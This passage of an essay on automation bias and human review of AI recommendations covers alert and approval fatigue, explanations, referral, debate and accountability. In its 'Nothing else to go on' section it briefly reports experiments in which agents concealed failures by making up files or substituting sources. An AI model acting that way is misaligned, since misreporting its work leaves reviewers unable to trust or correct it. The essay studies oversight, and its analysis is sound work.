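In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people who search images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. Reviewers do a similar task when they look for the occasional wrong recommendation among hundreds of right ones, so they can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are as perceptive as before.

Suppose every answer arouses some degree of suspicion in a reviewer. For right answers the suspicion averages 0 and for wrong answers 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She objects whenever it passes a certain line. If *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, and a missed error costs the same as a needless objection, the best place for the line is

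1.5 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) ÷ 3,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows what happens if she always puts the line there.

| Answers that are wrong | Errors she misses | Right answers she objects to | Errors missed per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 33 |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3% | 22 |
| 1% | 51% | 0.1% | 5 |

As the system improves, fewer errors get through in total, but she catches a smaller share of the errors it still makes. Her skill is the same in every row, but she has correctly learned that most of her suspicions are false alarms.

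The last row holds only if both mistakes do equal harm, and for rare errors they often don't. If a missed error did 99 times as much harm as a needless objection, the best line for a system that is wrong 1% of the time would be back at 1.5, and she would miss only 7% of its errors. But in every 1,000 answers, she would then object to 66 right ones to catch about nine wrong ones. Annoyed colleagues would tell her about the needless objections at once, while she might never hear about an error she missed.

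When errors are rare, reviewers may also spend less time on each file. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong for three weeks has less reason to read the next file to the end, and so may miss a suspicious detail on the last page.

### When most warnings are false

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, high doses, drugs that interact badly and other risks. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. The habit of dismissing them after seeing too many that didn't matter is called alert fatigue. The same software can cause both alert fatigue and the seemingly opposite habit of approving every recommendation.

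Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software flags 90% of the dangerous prescriptions and 10% of the safe ones.

| Message | Prescriptions | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 108 | 9 | 8.3% |
| No warning | 892 | 1 | 0.1% |

A doctor who dismisses every software warning will be right 92% of the time, and one who approves every prescription the software doesn't flag will be right 99.9% of the time. Daily experience therefore reinforces both habits, and the same doctor can easily reject nearly every warning while no longer checking prescriptions that have none.

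Ignoring the warnings is less reasonable than leaving the other prescriptions unchecked, even though most of the warnings are false. If checking a prescription properly takes two minutes, the doctor would spend 216 minutes on the 108 prescriptions with warnings and find nine dangerous ones, or one every 24 minutes. Checking the other 892 would take almost 30 hours and find only one dangerous prescription.

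Suppose that before the hospital bought the software, the doctor read every prescription carefully and caught six of the ten dangerous ones. If she now relies on the software instead of reading the prescriptions herself, she catches nine when she looks into every warning and none when she dismisses every warning by reflex. In the second case, the hospital would have been safer without the software, even though the software is equally accurate in both.

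Doctors' treatment of the other 892 prescriptions suggests that they trust the software a great deal, which a manager who looked only at how often they dismiss warnings might miss. In this example, they correctly treat it as much better at clearing prescriptions than at flagging bad ones, but they mistakenly act as if the 8.3% chance of error in a cleared prescription were zero.

### Too many approvals and too little time

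In the pathology experiment, the AI misled experts equally often with and without the ten-second limit, overturning 19 right answers out of 280 in each condition. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely, the difference could easily be due to chance.

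There is better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant change. But this may have been sensible, because the time limit made the experts' own estimates worse and didn't affect the AI's. If the AI's errors were typically as large as those of an expert with no time limit, and unrelated to the expert's errors, the best weight to give its estimate would be 0.50 without the limit and 0.56 with it, close to what the experts did.

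So time pressure can make it reasonable to rely on a machine, but a reviewer who relies on it will also follow its mistakes. The organisation that sets the pace has made that choice for the reviewer. The Polish job-centre clerks worked under this pressure every day and let nearly every score stand, mostly because they lacked time. A countdown in an experiment creates milder pressure because it ends after ten images. Rosbach and colleagues point out that real pathologists are short of time because they have so many cases.

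Coding agents give users an unusual amount to review. Claude Code by default asks the user to approve each action it takes. Suppose it asks for 300 approvals in a day. A user who spent a minute on each would need five hours, longer than some of the work would have taken by hand. At five seconds each, the user would finish in 25 minutes but could hardly understand many of the actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the result as approval fatigue, where users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

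Many users stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The figures don't show how often users in the other sessions rejected a request they had read. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026, and agents have become much more capable since.

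Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic thinks they were still supervising, but had switched from approving each step in advance to watching for trouble. That is plausible, and it may well be a better use of their attention than reading 300 requests.

Interruptions are an uncertain measure of vigilance, though. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a large sample of interruptions, and only 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had enough to continue alone. The comparison is also between people with different amounts of experience, and those who disliked giving up control may have stopped using the product long before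 their 750th session.

More worryingly, the same report shows that among customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of an agent's actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% in the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says one reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People are therefore less involved in the tasks where a mistake would probably be hardest to find afterwards. Most of the actions were low-risk by Claude's own estimate, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

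### Nothing else to go on

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss errors if everything they know about a case comes from the machine. Suppose a coding agent's work is right 90% of the time, and it reports that all tests passed after 95% of its good work and 80% of its bad work. The report has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, so reading it raises the probability that the work is right from 90% to about 91%. If the reviewer instead runs tests that good work passes 95% of the time and bad work 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability to almost 98%, which is more than a closer reading of the report would do.

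Developers do rely on the weaker kind of evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite experiments in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. An agent's explanation of its reasoning may not reflect what led to its actions either. A reviewer who approves on the basis of such a report hasn't checked the work itself, however carefully they read the report.

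In the study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues, contextual information about the case, which the radiologists couldn't get from the image, improved their performance on average, unlike the AI's predictions.

Farmers usually have evidence of this kind, because they can walk into the field. An office reviewer often sees only a score and the data behind it. If the data are wrong, for instance because someone typed in the wrong income, the score will still match them.

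### Whether overseeing AI wears people out

Mitchell and Ghosh, of the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, think these problems get worse with time. They sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, agent developers treat human review as something to add to a finished product, while the product erodes the abilities that review depends on.

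In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about what is happening at any moment. But the operator still has to take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the unusual situations that need the most skill. Mitchell and colleagues think the same applies to people who supervise AI agents. The problem may be worse for people who learn a job with an agent's help, since they may never acquire the skill.

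AI agents add a feedback loop that the machines Bainbridge described didn't have, because developers use people's approvals to judge and train the agents. A tired reviewer may approve a doubtful plan that an alert one wouldn't, because it reads smoothly. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer less careful. Raters who approve convincing wrong answers create the same danger, but here the reviewers' judgement also gets worse as training goes on.

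One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that someone using a search engine only has to evaluate a document, while someone supervising an agent has to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reply seems stronger. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that people do adapt in some way, though it isn't clear that they adapt well.

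Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but point out that people rarely study explanations closely, and that an explanation can itself be wrong or anchor the reviewer's judgment. They also argue that nobody has yet shown that well-trained agents will eventually need no supervision, as some people believe, and that training on people's preferences can't solve the problem if those preferences contribute to it.

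The evidence is uneven. Decades of experiments support the claims about anchoring, automation bias and inattention. The claim that using AI causes lasting damage to skills is based partly on people's own reports of boredom and distraction, and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Brain activity would be expected to change when people do less of the work, and that change doesn't show that they write worse essays a year later.

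The evidence that the skills matter is stronger. In the pathology experiment, the most experienced experts relied on the AI less than the least experienced did, by about 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic found that Claude Code users who knew the subject of their work succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors, and that coding skill did not help in the same way. If long use of agents wore away that knowledge, review would probably suffer. But both findings compare different people, so neither shows anyone losing knowledge.

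### People with AI and people without it

People often do better work with AI than without it. The pathology experts' average error fell from 14.4 points to 12.0 with AI. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent that helps security analysts sort emails that users have reported as possible fraud. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. Part of the gain in speed came from the order in which the agent arranged the emails, so the analysts could have found more attacks per minute without judging any single email better.

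Even the analysts who followed the coin toss seem to have benefited from using the agent. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says that 55% of the analyses done without AI in that study had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65. If the two groups of analysts were similar, the agent prevented many plain mistakes but also made choices that the analysts took to be their own. An organisation's reports could therefore become both better and much more alike, since everyone who used the same agent would tend to make the same choices.

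Comparing people who use AI only with people working alone also leaves out how well the AI does alone. According to Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decisions where one was much better than the other. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI system 90%, and the two together 85%. Together they are 15 percentage points more accurate than the person alone but 5 points less accurate than the AI alone, so whether working together looks like an improvement depends on which comparison is reported.

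Many of the AI systems in experiments published by 2024 were far weaker than today's. Better systems should improve the results of people who use them, but the errors reviewers need to find will be rarer. AI may also now outperform people by a wider margin in many tasks, and the meta-analysis found the losses in tasks where AI outperformed people.

None of these results refutes Mitchell and colleagues, because an hour-long experiment can't detect a skill fading over a year. Someone could do better work with AI and still become worse at noticing when it fails. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign professionals to work with or without AI for many months, then compare how well each group did the job unaided and how many of the AI's errors they caught.

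Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine AI predictions properly with what they already know, each case should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. Radiologists would still handle whole cases themselves, which might preserve the skills that Mitchell and colleagues fear they will lose. But if the AI got the easy cases, nobody would be checking them for its mistakes.

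## Changes to the review that help or fail to help

An organisation that has a person review every case can still change what the reviewer sees or must do before approving. If accuracy then rises, reviewers may have become better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or they may just be accepting more advice from a system that is usually right.

### Explaining the recommendation

An explanation might highlight the words that led a program to classify a review as negative, or give a paragraph of reasons. It is meant to help people recognize a bad recommendation by the flaws in its reasons.

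Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but they used AI systems far more accurate than the people, so anything that led people to accept more recommendations also made them more accurate. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI system that was right 87% of the time. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues instead chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve their accuracy beyond what they achieved when shown only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation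 whether or not it was right.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues found much the same with a newer model in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw photographs, specifications and an AI verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some also saw the AI's verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Half of each group also got written explanations.

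| What people saw | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The share of correct decisions, which Mishra and colleagues call "appropriate reliance", rose by five percentage points from the first group to the last. But people in the last group accepted more of the wrong verdicts (65%, against 56% in the first group) as well as more of the right ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts, a rough measure of how well people told them apart, was 12 points in the first group and 13 in the last.

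Across all four groups, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases. They replaced a correct verdict in 20.8% of cases and a wrong one in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. A person who accepted every verdict would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

When the AI's two separate verdicts agreed, people who could see them caught fewer of its mistakes. They rejected only 25% of wrong recommendations, compared with 37.5% among people who couldn't see the separate verdicts. Agreement was no evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not. Participants couldn't discover this because they never learned which of their decisions were right. Seeing the verdicts conflict made no difference, though in a working system conflict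 might well be a useful warning.

Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Suppose a grower gets a disease warning from a program, with the explanation that June was wet. She knows the reason for the warning but still has to assess the risk herself. If the explanation is instead that the lower leaves near the gate have spots, she can go and look.

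### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers can also add cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make it harder to accept a recommendation quickly and without thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a compulsory pause serves the same purpose.

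Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one, helped by a simulated AI system. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their choice. Some had to click a button to see the suggestion, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it.

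Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They didn't eliminate it, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. Because the main result combines all three designs, it is only weak evidence that answering first helps.

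Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few methods that improved reliance in the experiments they reviewed. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. In the heart-sound trial, answering first didn't protect physicians from a failing system.

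A reviewer's first answer may not be enough. Suppose, as in the heart-sound example, that the reviewer is right on 75% of cases and the AI on 90%. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 30 cases in 100. The AI will be wrong in 7.5 of those, so disagreement raises the chance that it is wrong from 10% to 25%. A reviewer who always sticks with their first answer will therefore be wrong in three out of four disagreements. One who always defers to the AI gains nothing from the extra work of answering first.

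The first answer becomes useful if a disagreement with the AI leads to a check. Checking those 30 cases conclusively would catch 7.5 of the AI's 10 errors and raise accuracy to 97.5%. But the reviewer has to make 100 full decisions to find the 30 cases, which is a lot of work if the decisions are minor. A hurried reviewer might also enter anything just to see the recommendation. First answers picked at random would disagree with the AI half the time, and the AI would be no more likely to be wrong in those cases than in the rest.

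### Showing confidence and passing on uncertain cases

Many AI systems can attach a confidence to each answer. The figure is accurate if, for example, the system is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 70%. To help people decide which answers to doubt, the confidence also has to be lower, on the whole, for wrong answers than for right ones. If a system is right 88% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 88%, the figure is perfectly accurate but is the same for right and wrong answers.

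Showing people the system's confidence has done little good. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods with no effect on appropriate reliance. An organisation can instead use confidence to decide who handles each case. In selective referral, the system's answer stands if its confidence is above a set level, and otherwise a person decides.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The task was to judge whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI system was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. The researchers then used the human vote only for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%. The benefit of referral is

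gain in accuracy = share of cases referred × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy),

with both accuracies measured on the referred cases. Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The raters in this test never saw the AI's verdict, so they couldn't anchor on it. Even reviewers who do see the verdict should find referred cases easier to improve. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer's doubt justifies an override across all the sentences only if it is more than seven times as likely to arise when the AI is wrong as when it is right. For the 280 uncertain sentences, that ratio only has to exceed about 1.5.

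However, referral does not catch errors in the answers the AI gave with high confidence. The AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were in sentences it referred. No person would have checked the other 125 or so, more than half of the total.

Referral barely improved accuracy in a broader test. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions about general and specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of them correctly, and the majority vote of lay people was right on 49.9%. The best referral rule reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so referring exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. But the AI's confidence was much the same for right and wrong answers, and on the deception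 questions it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

The participants weren't experts, and some of the questions were at graduate level, so specialists might have added more. But GPT-5-mini is well behind today's best systems. As systems improve, lay reviewers will probably be the better judge in fewer cases, however well the confidence works.

Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into smaller tasks, answer them, and pass the ones it was unsure about to a person. On the questions where the AI was least confident, this improved people's accuracy by 25 percentage points for long texts, but reduced it by almost 42 points for graduate-level science. It made no difference for deception. The AI had divided those conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, and hadn't included a task for checking whether anyone was behaving suspiciously. A person who sees only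 some of the tasks may never consider the problem they were supposed to catch.

### Room to adjust a forecast

Reviewers can make small changes to a recommendation if it is a number, but not if it is a yes-or-no verdict. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants modify a statistical model's forecasts. These participants were much more willing to use the model, even when they could make only small changes, and allowing larger changes made little difference. They also forecast better, because many would otherwise have relied on their own, less accurate forecasts.

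That improvement doesn't show that the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate. Suppose a model's forecasts miss by 10 points on average, and those of a person who refuses to use it miss by 20. If she agrees to use the model on condition that she can move each forecast by up to 2 points, and then moves every one the full 2 points in the wrong direction, the average miss is 12. Her adjustments made the model's forecasts worse, but she still does much better than she did without it. For someone who would have accepted the model anyway, the freedom to adjust helps only if the adjustments make the forecasts more accurate.

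Letting people adjust a forecast mainly reduces under-reliance. It does little about over-reliance, because a change of 2 points can't correct a forecast that is wrong by 40. To find out whether people's adjustments help, researchers have to compare the adjusted forecasts with both the originals and the forecasts people would have made alone.

As with any second opinion, an adjustment is most likely to help when the person knows something the model doesn't.

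The farmers in FARMSCAPE's "what if" sessions had a better kind of control because they could change the simulation's inputs, such as the soil measurements or the planting date. Correcting the soil depth gives the program information it lacked, whereas a farmer who lowers the predicted yield by half a tonne because it looks high may be allowing for a dry spring that the program has already included. But changing the inputs takes much longer than adjusting the result, and it requires a model that can be rerun for each farm.

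### Showing the evidence and leaving out the verdict

An AI system can also help a reviewer by finding evidence and leaving the reviewer to judge it. Jain and colleagues gave different groups of raters different parts of their fact-checking system's output, then compared the groups on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was lowest.

The only version that significantly improved overall accuracy showed raters search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, they did no worse than raters without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance).

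Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still when the AI was right, at 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Also showing them the AI's confidence didn't prevent this.

Combining referral with the evidence-only display raised accuracy on the full set of sentences to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for referral to unaided raters. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the unaided ratings were from an earlier round and the same pool of people took part in both. By a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a detectable difference to accuracy, and showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence now reduced it. An organisation that tests a display on new staff should therefore test it again once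 they have experience.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar contrast among people checking AI answers against documents. Compared with people who had only the document, those who also got an AI explanation accepted more answers and were worse at detecting errors. Those who also got relevant passages from the document accepted fewer answers and tended to reject some correct ones. Both made checking faster without reducing overall accuracy, so an organisation might choose between them based on whether accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones does more harm.

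Passages that an AI system has selected aren't fully independent of its answer. If the system searched only for pages that supported a claim, the quotations could all be genuine and still mislead. A second measurement is safer if it's made without the system, as when a grower counts the insects on a sample of plants herself. Such a check can settle a doubt too weak to justify overriding the recommendation.

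### Critics and debates

For some questions, a reviewer can't judge the evidence alone. Two methods use AI to help. An AI critic points out flaws in another system's answer. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, on the theory that it is harder to defend a falsehood than to expose one.

AI critics can be good at finding flaws without improving people's judgment. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a 2024 system that outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI alone.

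Debate has done better in some trials. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and participants could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

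The single adviser was a weak comparison, though, because the researchers had it argue for the wrong answer about half the time. Their figures imply that people were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, a single adviser would match the debate once it was right about 70% of the time, and many real systems are more accurate than that. The trial is therefore good evidence that debate protects people from an unreliable adviser, but it isn't good evidence that debate works better than a reliable adviser.

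Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, set a harder test by using an AI that was right 75% of the time and telling people that it was usually right. In their first study, 192 people discussed difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with an older OpenAI model. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the AI. But on the questions that the AI got wrong, where a reviewer is needed, people who had read both sides were right more often than those who hadn't.

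People had much more time in the second study. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Neither group was more accurate than someone who accepted every answer would have been. The research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

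In a newer trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used stronger debaters, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to argue about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges in each type of session to start with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single adviser, which again argued for either side, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

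This supports the idea that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The people who read debates also started about ten points lower than those with a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy after a debate to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

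Organisations could save money by having a weaker AI model judge the debate, but the results were unreliable. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance.

Debate's record may be mixed partly because it only helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but otherwise didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Jain and colleagues tested a one-round version by showing some raters two AI analyses of the same sentence that reached opposite verdicts. This didn't mislead raters when the AI's own verdict was wrong, but it didn't help them when that verdict was right.

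### When the critic makes the same mistakes

The debaters in both trials were copies of a single model. If that model has learned something false, the copy assigned to argue for the right answer may lack the fact it needs to win. A critic built from the same model may likewise fail to detect an error in the first answer.

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a critic flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Only 2.4% of the answers that pass the critic are wrong. Now suppose that 60 of the wrong answers result from a false assumption that the critic also makes, so it flags only 10% of those. Then 7.1% of the answers that pass are wrong, not much below the original 10%. In both cases the reviewer sees only that the critic found no fault. Reviewers could easily treat that as confirmation, as the car buyers did when they saw two matching verdicts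 from one model.

Offering alternatives has a similar limit. When Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it had little confidence, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17 percentage points on questions the AI answered correctly on its own, but by only 5 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. People tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

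An AI critic from a different developer, or one with access to different data, should make fewer of the same errors as the first system. But different models are trained on much of the same text, so an organisation can't assume that their errors are independent. It has to count how many of the first system's known errors the critic catches.

### The changes compared

The table shows the direction of each effect in the trials described above. Most of these trials tested lay people on short tasks, so the results may differ for experienced staff.

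| Change | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Cost in time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the verdict | None or an increase, unless the explanation makes checking easy | Reduces it | A short read | Strong |
| Separate verdicts from one model | Increases it when they agree | Reduces it when they agree | A short read | One experiment |
| Answering first, or a forced delay | Reduces it in some trials, not in others | Unclear | From 30 seconds to a full decision on every case | Mixed |
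| Showing confidence | None, or an increase when shown with a verdict | Small or none | Seconds | Moderate |
| Referring uncertain cases | Avoids it if people judge without the AI's answer, but leaves confident errors unchecked | Depends on people's skill at the referred cases | Saves time, since people see fewer cases | One clear gain, one negligible |
| Small adjustments to a forecast | Little | Reduces it | Seconds | Good on acceptance, weak on whether the adjustments help |
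| Evidence without a verdict | None or a reduction | Reduces it in one trial, may increase it in another | Saved time in one trial | Moderate, but the benefit can fade with practice |
| Debate, or arguments for both sides | Often reduces it | No clear improvement | About 11 minutes a claim in one trial | Mixed |
| AI-written list of points to check | No clear change | No clear change | Part of about 20 minutes' research | One trial |

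## Responsibility, legal duties and tests of the reviewer

Even a well-designed display helps only if the reviewer has a reason to use it. An employee who approves a wrong score often faces no penalty, but may get into trouble for rejecting a correct one.

### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose an organisation considers both kinds of error equally costly, so it wants its reviewers to override any recommendation that is more likely to be wrong than right. But a wrong override brings a reviewer ten times as much trouble as a wrong approval, because someone who approved can always say they followed the system. By the formula for the action threshold, a reviewer who wants to stay out of trouble should override only if the probability that the recommendation is wrong is above

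10 ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 0.91.

This reviewer will approve a score that they are 80% sure is wrong. Better training won't help much, because the reviewer already thinks the score is wrong. A grower doesn't have this conflict, since she pays for both a needless spray and a lost crop.

The Polish job-centre clerks feared this kind of trouble, some with good reason. According to TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the office of the European Data Protection Supervisor, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The report also describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and sent out debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices and could have stopped them, but their targets rewarded the number issued, and many staff processed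 notices without a proper check.

Employees may also put their employer's interests first even when they have no target to meet. TechDispatch cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination, and others saw recommendations from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

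Holding people responsible for accuracy can reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people doing simulated flight tasks showed less of this bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But an employer can hold reviewers responsible for accuracy only if it finds out which decisions were right. If it hears only about the errors that reviewers let through, it may push them to reject good recommendations. A reviewer who gets ten times as much trouble for a wrong approval as for a wrong override should reject anything with more than about a 9% chance of being wrong.

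### Blamed for failures they could not control

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little power to prevent a failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, by leaving its nearest operator with the blame.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which turned a minor fault into a partial meltdown. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

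Rules can build this kind of blame into a system. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Elish explains that American certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

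In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking that came with the car. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

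The driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone, so she bore some blame. Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the people who designed the system or set the working conditions. She illustrates this with a few famous accidents, which can't show how often it happens, and she writes about public blame rather than legal liability. She also describes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because months of investigation had preceded the news reports.

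If reviewers were never blamed, they would have no reason to check recommendations. A fairer rule would hold them responsible for what they could have noticed and changed, and their managers responsible for the rest. A clerk who has two minutes per file can fairly be blamed for missing an obvious contradiction, but not for failing to phone the applicant.

### Advice with a guarantee

Some companies now sell farm advice and take on part of the risk. BASF, a German company that makes fungicides and other farm chemicals, sells the Healthy Fields service under its digital brand, xarvio. In the original version, which BASF (2019) announced, a contractor carried out the recommended treatments and the farmer received compensation if disease damaged the leaves beyond an agreed level.

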